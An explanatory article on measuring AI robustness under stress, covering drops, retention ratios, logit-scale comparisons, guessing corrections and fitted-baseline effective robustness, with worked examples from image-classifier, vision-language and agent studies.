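# Capability-adjusted robustness metrics for AI systems under stress

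## What a fall in score does and does not show

Capability-adjusted robustness metrics measure how well an AI system keeps working under stress, after adjusting for how capable it was to begin with. AI systems usually score lower on a test when photographs are blurred, a user words a request unusually, software fails or someone attacks the system. Evaluators want to compare these falls between systems, but the size of a fall depends partly on the system's starting score. A system that answers nearly everything correctly can lose far more points than one that barely beats guessing.

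The approach comes from image classification. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two widely used labelled image datasets. Models lost accuracy on the new tests, and the size of the loss closely tracked their original accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defined "effective robustness" as the accuracy a model achieves on the new test beyond what its original score would predict.

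### Stressors, clean scores and stressed scores

Official definitions of robustness are broad. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, borrows an international standard's definition of a robust system as one that maintains its level of performance as circumstances vary. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, gives a computable definition, the measured difference between a system's correctness with and without a disturbance. Neither definition specifies which disturbance or which aspect of performance to consider. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call these gaps "robustness to what" and "robustness of what". The gaps matter in practice because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no metric or threshold.

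A stressor is a change in inputs, tools or surroundings that makes a task harder without changing its goal. The clean score is a system's score under ordinary conditions, and the stressed score is its score on the same test, or a matched one, with the stressor applied. The drop is the clean score minus the stressed score, in percentage points, and the retention ratio is the stressed score divided by the clean score.

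One kind of stressor is a distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to train or first test a system and the data it now receives. Recht and colleagues gathered new pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and had workers label the pictures under the original instructions. ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, scored 78.3% on the old pictures and 67.0% on the new ones, a drop of 11.3 points and a retention ratio of 0.86.

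A corrupted input is a picture or text that has been damaged. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) distorted the images shown to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A mild blur, like that of frosted glass, lowered nine models' scores on MMBench, a test of visual understanding, by about 8 points on average. Severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6 points, so how bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

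A paraphrased instruction keeps the meaning and changes the words. For example, a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). Models of the same generation can differ a good deal in how much rewording lowers their scores. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took the most damaging of several kinds of rewording and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points, and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7.

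Agents are systems that carry out tasks by calling other software, so faults in these tools matter. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools that returned errors, garbled results or long silences, in proportions drawn from public bug reports. The agents' average score for how well they completed tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The share of runs that finished fell much less, from 95–100% to 88–97%, depending on the agent. How severe the faults appear therefore depends on whether an evaluator grades the work or counts finished runs.

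In an attack, someone deliberately manipulates the system's input, for example by hiding a command in a web page that an agent will read or planting false instructions in a tool's description. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish this from disturbances that arise on their own, because an attacker designs the input to make an error as likely as possible. A stressed score under attack therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the system.

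### What a drop mixes together

A drop in score does not by itself show whether the model is fragile or the second test is harder. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop on their new pictures. The first was sampling luck, which could not account for it, since the margin of error on a score with 10,000 photographs is about one point either way and the ImageNet models lost 11 to 14 points. The second was that researchers had inflated the old scores by tuning their models to the old test for years. Later models had presumably been through more of this tuning, so they should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old, but they gained more. The remaining explanation was a difference between the pictures themselves, and the team could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new candidates. This reasoning requires many models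 tested on both sets, so it cannot be applied to one model alone.

The size of a fall also depends on how far the score could fall. On MMBench, the open-weight model Molmo2-8B starts at 88.4%, and the worst of the 133 distortion settings that Saxena and colleagues tried lowers its score by 33.9 points. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test in the style of professional exams, it starts at 31.2% and the worst setting lowers its score by 5.6 points. The smaller fall doesn't show that the model handles distortion better on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues also ran both tests without the pictures, and found that seeing the picture added 48.4 points to this model's score on MMBench but only 7.4 on MMMU-Pro. The worst distortion therefore removed about 70% of that gain on MMBench and about 76% on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro percentage rests on about thirty answers out of 532, so the two are better read as similar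 than as ranked.

An unchanged score can also mislead. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after they are reworded, but ten answers have gone from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The score is the same, but a fifth of the results have changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can mask this instability, and recommends testing models on several wordings of each question. Romanou and colleagues measure it directly by checking how often a model's result on the same question flips between variants. They find that these flips can make up as much as half of the variation in a model's results. They ran each variant only once, so that figure also includes any randomness that would have appeared if they had run the same wording twice, and they treat it as an upper bound.

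### Three questions about the same fall

NIST notes that a system's developer and the organisation that deploys it may perceive the same characteristic differently. For robustness, their views differ because they need answers to different questions.

The stressed score measures how well a system does under stress, which is what a deployer needs to know. If a company needs 75% of customer requests handled while its booking software is misbehaving, a system that handles 80% in those conditions is good enough and one that handles 52% is not, regardless of their clean scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial environment, and a minimum stressed score would work in the same way. Clean scores are not a reliable substitute, because Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of disturbance changed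 the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

A developer repairing a product asks how much performance the system loses under a fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026) describes a testing tool that records an agent's run with working tools, repeats the run with a fault inserted, and lets the developer switch on a remedy and test it against the same fault. For the weakest of five agents, retrying failed calls raised success on timeouts from as little as 30% of cases to 100%. When the agent's tool returned out-of-date information, success stayed at 30% or 40% whatever the remedy. Because the developer is comparing an agent with itself on the same task, the drop in score needs no adjustment for differences in starting ability.

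A researcher testing an intervention, such as a training method meant to make models more robust, needs to know whether a system loses more under stress than expected for its ability. If the method also makes models more accurate in general, their stressed scores will probably rise anyway. Results on CIFAR-10, the smaller of the two picture collections that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, show how the plain drop in score can mislead. Wide ResNet fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, while VGG, an older design, fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. Wide ResNet lost about two points less, so it looks more robust. But more accurate models generally lost less on this test. Based on the overall trend, the expected score was 89.4% for a model with Wide ResNet's original accuracy and 84.5% for one with VGG's. Both models did better than expected by less than half a point, so Wide ResNet's higher original accuracy is roughly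 enough to explain its smaller loss.

Only this last question requires adjusting for capability. Rabanser and colleagues consider and reject the objection that the question has no interesting answer because a sufficiently capable system is robust anyway.

### The same two models on three scales

To say that a loss is larger than expected, one must first decide how to measure it, and that decision can change which system comes out worse. For example, a stressor might lower one hypothetical model's score from 90% to 80% and another's from 60% to 52%. The first model loses more percentage points (10 versus 8), but the second loses a larger share of its original score (about 13% versus 11%).

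| Measure | Model A | Model B | Loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 90 − 80 = 10 points | 60 − 52 = 8 points | A |
| Retention ratio | 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89 | 52 ÷ 60 = 0.87 | B |
| Fall on the logit scale | 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 | 0.41 − 0.08 = 0.33 | A, by far |

The logit scale replaces an accuracy *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. At 90%, model A gives nine right answers for each wrong one, and ln 9 is 2.20. At 80% it gives four, and ln 4 is 1.39. Model B goes from 1.5 right answers per wrong one to about 1.08, and the logarithms of these odds are 0.41 and 0.08. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors and adds 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. A looks so much worse than B on this scale because its errors doubled, from 10 in a hundred to 20, while B's rose by only a fifth, from 40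 to 48.

Each measure assumes a different definition of equal loss. A model that starts at 90% and loses as much as model B would end at 82% if equal loss means the same number of percentage points, at 78% if it means keeping the same proportion of the clean score, and at about 87% if it means the same fall on the logit scale. Model A's actual score of 80% is worse than the first figure, better than the second and much worse than the third. All three calculations are correct, but they don't show which assumption suits a given stressor.

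Published studies use different measures. Saxena and colleagues mainly report drops in points. Iannillo and colleagues compare the share of the fault-free score kept by a model of 20 billion parameters and one of 120 billion, and find that the larger model keeps no larger a share. Rabanser and colleagues also use this ratio, but cap it at 1 so that a system that improves under stress gets no extra credit. They concede that their way of separating reliability from capability is a subjective design choice.

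### Fitted lines, residuals and correlations

Another way to proceed is to let a group of other models show what loss is normal. Draw a graph with one dot for each model, its clean score along the horizontal axis and its stressed score up the vertical. If the dots lie roughly in a row, one can draw the straight line that passes closest to them, usually the one that makes the squared vertical distances from the dots as small as possible in total. That is a fitted line. The models behind the dots are the reference models, and the line is the simplest form of baseline function, a rule that turns a clean score into an expected stressed score. For CIFAR-10 Recht and colleagues obtained

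stressed score = 1.69 × clean score − 72.7,

with both scores in per cent. The slope of 1.69 means that each extra point on the old test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one, so the gap between the two scores narrowed as models improved. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11.

A residual is the vertical distance from a model's dot to the line, calculated as its stressed score minus the score the line predicts. Suppose the reference models for A and B follow the line 1.2 × clean score − 25. A has a clean score of 90%, so the line predicts a stressed score of 83%. It scores 80%, which is a residual of −3 points, so it held up worse than expected. B has a clean score of 60%, so the line predicts 47%. It scores 52%, which is a residual of +5 points, so it held up better than expected. These residuals depend on the choice of reference models. A different set might have given the line 0.8 × clean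 score + 5, and A's residual would then be +3 points and B's −1.

How much a model's distance from the line shows also depends on how closely the dots follow the line. The correlation, *r*, measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when all the dots lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no straight-line trend, and −1 when they all lie exactly on a falling line. Its square, *r*², is the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for. Taori and colleagues, who put both axes on the logit scale, found an *r*² that rounds to 1.00 between accuracy on the old and the new ImageNet pictures, and 0.83 for a set of frames from online videos. When the fit is looser, as with the video frames, ordinary scatter can put a model further from its expected score. A strong correlation also doesn't mean that the models are robust. The ImageNet models kept almost exactly to their line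 and still lost 11 to 14 points.

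## Differences, ratios and degradation curves

An evaluator who has tested only one or two models cannot fit a line through them, but can still calculate a drop or a ratio. These measures also contain a baseline function, but the evaluator sets its slope by choosing a formula instead of estimating it from reference models.

### The lines behind the formulas

Write *c* for the clean score and *s* for the stressed score. The common measures are:

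- drop = *c* − *s*
- relative degradation, also called the performance drop rate = (*c* − *s*) ÷ *c*
- retention ratio = *s* ÷ *c*
- capped ratio = *s* ÷ *c*, or 1 if *s* is larger than *c*
- fall on the logit scale = logit(*c*) − logit(*s*)

Two models have the same drop *k* when both lie on the line *s* = *c* − *k*, which has a slope of 1. They have the same retention ratio *r* when both lie on *s* = *r* × *c*, a line through zero with slope *r*. Stress usually lowers scores, so *r* is usually below 1, and a better model should then lose more points than a weaker one if the ratio is constant. Relative degradation is one minus the ratio, so it uses the same line. An equal fall in logits gives a line with a slope of 1 when both axes use the logit scale. On ordinary axes it gives a curve, with the largest expected losses in the middle of the range and small ones near 0% and 100%.

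The CIFAR-10 line that Recht and colleagues fitted shows how these assumptions can fail. Two hypothetical models that lie exactly on this line would each lose only the accuracy that is normal for their clean score.

| | Clean score 80% | Clean score 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed score on the line | 62.5% | 79.4% |
| Drop | 17.5 points | 10.6 points |
| Retention ratio | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Fall on the logit scale | 0.88 | 0.85 |

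As with Wide ResNet and VGG, the drop makes the better model look more robust, although neither model departs from the trend. The ratio does the same, and its baseline is even further from the trend, because a constant ratio implies that better models lose more points, while on this test they lose fewer. A constant loss in logits is close to the trend for these pictures, but that need not hold for another stressor.

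Because the cap removes gains and leaves losses alone, chance variation is enough to pull the average capped ratio below 1.

Other measures divide by the result of a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They count errors instead of correct answers and use AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the reference. For each kind of damage,

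corruption error = sum of the model's five error rates ÷ sum of AlexNet's five error rates

relative corruption error = sum of the model's five increases over its clean error rate ÷ sum of AlexNet's five increases.

Dividing by AlexNet's result stops the hardest kinds of damage from dominating an average over all 15, but it does not adjust for the new model's capability. Corruption error uses AlexNet's result as the expected result whatever the new model's clean score, so its baseline has a slope of zero. Relative corruption error divides the new model's drop by AlexNet's drop, so its baseline has a slope of 1.

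Corruption error and relative corruption error can give different impressions. Suppose damage raises the reference model's error rate from 40% to 70% and a newer model's from 20% to 50%. The newer model's corruption error is 50 ÷ 70, or 0.71, which suggests a clear improvement. Its relative corruption error is 30 ÷ 30, or 1, which suggests no improvement. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real classifiers, where corruption error fell considerably between AlexNet and the later ResNet models while relative corruption error barely changed. Concluding from this that robustness did not improve assumes that models losing the same number of percentage points are equally robust.

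### Interactions that depend on the scale

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. In *On Interpretation of Interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered memory experiments that show an interaction, meaning that one factor seems to change the effect of another. Test scores reflect memory strength only indirectly, and nobody knows the exact relation between the two. Loftus showed that stretching or compressing the scale of the scores, while keeping them in the same order, can remove some interactions but not others.

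Whether stress and ability appear to interact can depend on the scale. Suppose stress lowers a strong model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and a weak model's from 60% to 40%. The weak model loses twice as many percentage points, which suggests an interaction. On the logit scale there is none, because the odds of a right answer fall by a factor of 2.25 for both models, from 9 to 4 and from 1.5 to 0.67. But if the strong model had fallen to 35%, below the weak model's 40%, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores could remove the interaction.

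A change in ranking is therefore better evidence than a difference between two drops, provided it is too large to be noise. Romanou and colleagues compared the rankings of six open-weight models before and after each kind of disturbance, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. Putting quotation marks or line breaks around the question lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left it between 0.87 and 0.91. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, so the lower figures mean that models often moved several places.

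The choice of stressor can matter as much as the scale. In *Brittlebench*, the most damaging change to words, such as typos or missing words, lowered the scores of all eight models, including the two commercial ones, by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Padding around the question lowered GPT-5's score by only 0.8 points, but it lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, by 21.6. An average over stressors would hide that these models respond similarly to word changes but very differently to padding.

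### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, part of the clean score is luck, and stress doesn't take the luck away. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random for the rest, with a chance *g* of being right. Its accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*, so *k* = (*a* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*).

Dividing the stressed *k* by the clean *k* gives the share of its knowledge that the model retains, (*s* − *g*) ÷ (*c* − *g*). For example, if a model's score falls from 30% to 27% on a four-option test, where guessing would give 25%, its margin over guessing falls from 5 points to 2. It has kept 40% of its knowledge, although the plain ratio of 0.90 suggests it has kept nearly all of it.

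The correction greatly amplifies noise in scores near the floor. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a score of 30% is almost three points either way, which is more than half of the 5 points in the denominator. A corrected ratio from such a test is too imprecise to support more than a few conclusions.

It also assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks at random from all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, not a quarter. A model that stops giving answers in the required form under stress can score below 25%, which makes its corrected retention negative. Measuring the floor instead of assuming it avoids part of the problem. Saxena and colleagues did this by running their visual tests without the pictures.

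Correcting for guessing can change published conclusions. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, Wang and Bagci (2026) audited 20 studies of what language models lose when they are damaged or compressed. In nine of the 13 fragility rankings they could recalculate, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after a correction for guessing or a comparison within a single answer format. For instance, in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed layers from models, which then retained 81–91% of their scores on classification tests but only 46–63% on tests that require a written answer. With chance set to zero, the gap in retention fell from 27–40 percentage points to 6–25. Wang and Bagci read some of the underlying numbers off graphs,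 so their recalculated values are approximate.

### The second clean run

Another common adjustment is to take only the tasks a system solved without stress and report the share it still solves under stress. This excludes tasks that were always beyond the system, but it may not fully remove differences in capability, because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed.

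Suppose an agent solves each task 70% of the time and passes 70 of 100 tasks on the first run. If it then repeats those 70 tasks under the same ordinary conditions, it will pass about 49, an apparent loss of 30% without any stressor.

The size of this false loss depends on how the agent's successes are spread over the tasks. If the agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected share of its successes that it repeats is the sum of the *pᵢ*² divided by the sum of the *pᵢ*. An agent that always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 40% of the time has a clean score of 70% and repeats 83% of its successes. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same clean score but repeats all of its successes. A clean score of 70% can therefore come with a false loss anywhere from 0% to 30%.

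A second clean run shows how much of the loss would have occurred without stress. Suppose an agent solves each task 70% of the time, so it repeats 70% of its earlier successes in the second clean run. If it repeats 56% of them under stress, it has kept 80% of its normal performance, not 56%. Without the second run, comparisons between models also favour the more capable one. Under a stressor that had no effect, an agent that solves each task 95% of the time would show a false loss of 5%, compared with 30% for the first agent, and so would look far more robust.

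A model's output can vary between runs even at its most predictable setting. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. They still ran every task five times, because rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers can change the output. They score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability that the agent solves it. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.16 if it succeeds 70% of the time. Consistency was low for all the models they tested.

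Worst-case measures need the same control. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of agent evaluation, gives formulas for average success over several disturbed versions of a task and for worst-case success, which counts a task only if the agent solves every version. An agent with an independent 90% chance of solving each of five versions has only a 59% chance of solving them all. If it also solves the original wording 90% of the time, it has the same 59% chance of solving it five times in five clean runs. The evaluator should therefore compare worst-case success with success on all five clean runs, not with a single clean score.

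### Fifteen agents under three stressors

Rabanser and colleagues have made the fullest use of capped ratios for agents so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was tau-bench, where an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

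For each model they gave the capped ratios for three stressors equal weight in an overall robustness score.

The first stressor was faulty tools. Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. Most faults were timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors, or lost connections, and a few were incomplete or garbled replies.

The second changed the agent's environment without changing the information in it. An airline database might return "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", write 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM, and wrap the reply in another layer of data.

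For the third, GPT-4o generated five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. In one example, a long question about the population of a capital city became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

The ratios for faults and environment changes were near 1 on tau-bench and high for most models on GAIA. The ratios for paraphrases varied much more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreadings do little harm on tau-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls are valid. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can send the agent on a different search.

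Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with wording. Their fault test was milder than the 20% rate suggests. In their published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, of cases, so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls would meet a fault on roughly one task in five. Iannillo and colleagues, who passed realistic faults directly to agents, saw the quality of completed work fall by more than half. The high ratios are therefore better evidence of a weak stressor than of strong agents. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents meet in use.

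The paraphrases have a different weakness, which is that they can make the task easier. One printed paraphrase of the Eiffel Tower question asks directly for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country and its capital. If a paraphrase helps some agents and confuses others, the ratio can stay near 1, and the cap hides any net gain.

The measure makes two further findings hard to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness did not vary systematically with the difficulty of GAIA tasks, and they infer that the two are largely independent. But ratios near 1 at every level of difficulty could hardly have shown a relationship. They also report that robustness generally improves with model size. That may be true, but on a test like the rebuilt CIFAR-10, the retention ratio rises with the clean score even among models that follow the trend exactly.

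### Rising doses of stress

A ceiling like this one is a reason to test at more than one strength. An evaluator can raise the dose of a stressor step by step and plot the score against the dose to get a degradation curve. The simplest summary is the area under the curve, which for equally spaced doses is roughly the average score. ImageNet-C's corruption error aggregates over five severities in this way. Dividing the area by the clean score gives an average retention ratio, which rests on the same assumption of proportional loss.

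The area under a degradation curve depends on the highest dose tested. Suppose one model scores 90%, 85%, 60% and 30% as the dose rises, and another scores 75%, 72%, 68% and 62%. Over all four levels, the second model has the higher average, 69% against 66%. Over the first two, the first model leads by 87.5% to 73.5%. Choosing between these rankings requires knowing how often each dose occurs in practice.

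Real curves aren't always smooth either. When Romanou and colleagues added increasing numbers of typos to prompts, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B declined fairly steadily. With more spaces and line breaks, accuracy stayed level or moved up and down, and with more quotation marks, it fell sharply once many had been added. Combining stressors makes the curves even harder to predict. Pairs of stressors lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by up to about 45% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the loss depended on which stressor came first.

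A threshold avoids averaging by giving the highest dose at which performance is still acceptable. The best-known example is effective context length, the amount of text a language model can handle well, as opposed to the amount it accepts. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

RULER, which Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RULER: What's the Real Context Size of Your Long-Context Language Models?*, sets one pass mark for every model. The mark is 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on texts of 4,000 tokens. All the models in the study accepted at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the mark at that length.

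*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by removing words shared by the question and the passage that answers it. For example, a model might have to work out who has been to Dresden from a sentence saying that someone lives beside the Semper Opera House. Each model's pass mark is 85% of its own score on short texts. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts, so its pass mark was 84.4%. At 32,000 tokens it scored 69.7%, below its pass mark.

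The two rules differ in the same way as a stressed score and a retention ratio. A model that scores 84% at every length never reaches RULER's mark, so it has no effective length. Under NoLiMa's rule it needs only 71.4%, so it passes at every length. A threshold also magnifies small differences. Evaluators usually double the length between tests. If two models differ by a point or two at 16,000 tokens, one just above the mark and the other just below, the first gets twice the effective length of the second.

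Guessing affects these curves as well. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured how task performance falls as the surrounding text grows. Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems with written answers, and 20.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Wang and Bagci calculate that, after correcting for guessing, the model lost 48% of its score on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU, which would make MMLU the more affected task despite its smaller drop in points.

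### The order in which capabilities fail

Wang and Bagci tested whether a model's capabilities fail in a fixed order as damage to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, increases. They did not stress the model's inputs or tools. They damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in up to seven ways each. Four were random: adding noise, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were practical compression methods: Wanda and SparseGPT, which prune weights that seem unimportant, and GPTQ, which stores weights with fewer digits. Each model answered questions from 16 tasks in four formats, from choosing among options to writing the answer twice.

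They corrected scores for guessing, divided them by the undamaged score, and fitted the equation

share retained = exp(−*n* × *h*).

Here *h* is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks at a given dose, and *n* is the fragility of one task in one format. At a strength of 0.5, a task with a fragility of 1 keeps 61% of its score and a task with a fragility of 2 keeps 37%. At a strength of 1, they keep 37% and 14%. Because retention ratios change with the dose and *n* does not, *n* is a better basis for comparing tasks than a ratio from any single dose.

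The equation fitted well, explaining 70–95% of the variation depending on the model and the damage. The order of the tasks was nearly the same whatever the damage. The typical correlation between the effects of two random kinds of damage on the same model was 0.90, and between random damage and compression it was 0.875. The order was also largely similar across models, except under GPTQ, where the correlation between models was only about 0.1. The order did not hold reliably for long answers such as code or step-by-step reasoning, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their position, short of the 75% standard the researchers had set in advance.

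Fragility under random damage depended heavily on the answer format. It was typically 1.5 times as high for a bare written answer as for choosing among options, and 8 times as high for writing the answer twice. In the write-twice format, 83% of the errors at intermediate damage broke the template, and 79% of those responses still contained the right answer.

In six of seven models, the answer margin predicted a task's fragility better than clean accuracy did. This margin is the gap between the log-probabilities that the undamaged model gives to the right answer and to the best wrong one. Tasks with small margins failed early. Removing the effect of clean accuracy from the tasks' fragilities lowered the correlation between models only from 0.95 to 0.92, while removing the effect of the margin lowered it to 0.68. A baseline that uses only clean accuracy will predict the same loss for two tasks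 with the same clean score, even if their margins differ.

Wang and Bagci also compared predictions based on proportional loss with predictions that account for each task's fragility. They estimated the strength of each compression from four tasks and predicted the accuracy left on the other twelve. Predictions that assumed every task loses the same fraction were typically wrong by 20–21 percentage points. Using each task's own fragility, measured earlier under random damage, reduced the error to 11–12 points. The fragility-based predictions were better in all 23 combinations of model and compression method, though they missed the target of 10 points. Two random runs of the same damage at the same dose differed by about 12 points, which left little room for improvement. Fragilities borrowed from other model families worked almost as well, with an error of 12–12.5 points, so an evaluator can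 form a useful expectation of what a model will lose before measuring that model's own fragilities.

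## The residual from a fitted baseline

Effective robustness is the residual from a line fitted to reference models, so the expected loss doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Taori and colleagues illustrate the need for it with two classifiers. When the images change, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the changed images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5, so they want a measure that ranks the first as more robust.

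### Computing effective robustness

The calculation has five steps, with *c* and *s* again standing for the clean and stressed scores.

1. Choose the reference models. Taori and colleagues used 78 "standard" ImageNet classifiers, whose developers trained them only on the usual ImageNet pictures and added nothing meant to improve robustness.
2. Convert both accuracies of every reference model to logits.
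3. Fit the straight line logit(*s*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*c*) through the resulting points.
4. Enter the clean accuracy of the model under judgement and convert the answer back to an accuracy. This gives the baseline function, β(*c*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × logit(*c*)))).
5. Subtract the prediction from the observed score. Effective robustness is ρ = *s* − β(*c*).

Suppose the fitted line has *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1. The first classifier's clean accuracy of 80% is 1.39 in logits, so the line predicts 0.89, which converts back to 70.8%. It scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +4.2 points. The second classifier's clean accuracy of 90% is 2.20 in logits, so the line predicts 1.70, or 84.5%. It scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −8.5 points.

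The logits in step 2 are an empirical choice. Taori and colleagues used logits because these gave the best straight-line fits on their tests. They warn that another shift may follow a different trend, or one that also depends on a model's architecture.

The line is fitted in logits, but the residual is measured in percentage points, so its size depends partly on the model's predicted score. A model that beats its prediction by 0.3 logits gets a residual of +7.4 points if the prediction was 50%, but only +2.4 if it was 90%. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no logit, so it can't be included in the fit without some adjustment.

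### Relative robustness

A very poor model can have a positive residual. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on blurred pictures. It scored 31.9% on the original ImageNet test, against 76.1% for the same design with ordinary training. Its effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet pictures was +1.3 points, because it scored slightly above the baseline for models with such low original accuracy. The most accurate model in the study, which scored 88.3% on the original test, had an effective robustness of +1.1 points.

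Their second measure catches this. Relative robustness is the absolute gain that an intervention brings under stress,

τ = stressed accuracy with the intervention − stressed accuracy without it.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) requires a useful intervention to raise accuracy under stress (a positive τ) and to bring it above what the fitted baseline predicts (a positive ρ). A positive τ alone may reflect only a general gain in accuracy. A positive ρ alone may mean that accuracy fell both with and without stress, but fell less under stress than the baseline predicts.

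The second pattern was common among adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from pictures altered to fool them. One test counts a model as correct only if it gives the right answer on every frame in a run of near-identical video frames. On this test, adversarially trained ResNet-50 models had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so a user who cared about accuracy on those videos would have done better with the ordinary ResNet-50.

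Relative robustness needs a "before" model. It can't rank classifiers from different developers, and effective robustness can.

### What the method found on ImageNet

The 2020 study tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The classifiers included standard models, 86 models that used a robustness technique, and 30 trained on far more data.

Taori and colleagues separated natural shifts, which use unedited pictures, from synthetic ones, which alter existing pictures. Four of their seven natural shifts were new collections, made up of the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a set of objects photographed in varied scenes, and two sets of single video frames. Two more scored a model by its worst answer on a video frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. The last, ImageNet-A, contained photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The synthetic shifts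 included 38 kinds of corruption, changes of artistic style, and small changes computed to cause errors.

Most robustness techniques left models close to the line on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on more data, but its effect was small and uneven. On the rebuilt ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of +2.1 points, and a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures had +1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had −0.2. The most accurate model dropped 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line.

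To test whether the amount of data alone affected robustness, the team trained models on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, or on fewer categories. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Because the team could only shrink ImageNet, the results don't show whether a larger dataset would help.

Robustness to synthetic damage was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to computed attacks. Corruption robustness was a better predictor for one of the video sets, with a correlation of 0.61. A residual therefore measures robustness to one stressor, and an evaluator should not report it as a general trait of the model.

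ImageNet-A also showed that a single line can be the wrong baseline. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select its images scored close to chance, while among more accurate models each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted the two ranges separately. If they had fitted one line across both, the change in slope would have looked like a difference in robustness between models, when it came from how the test was built.

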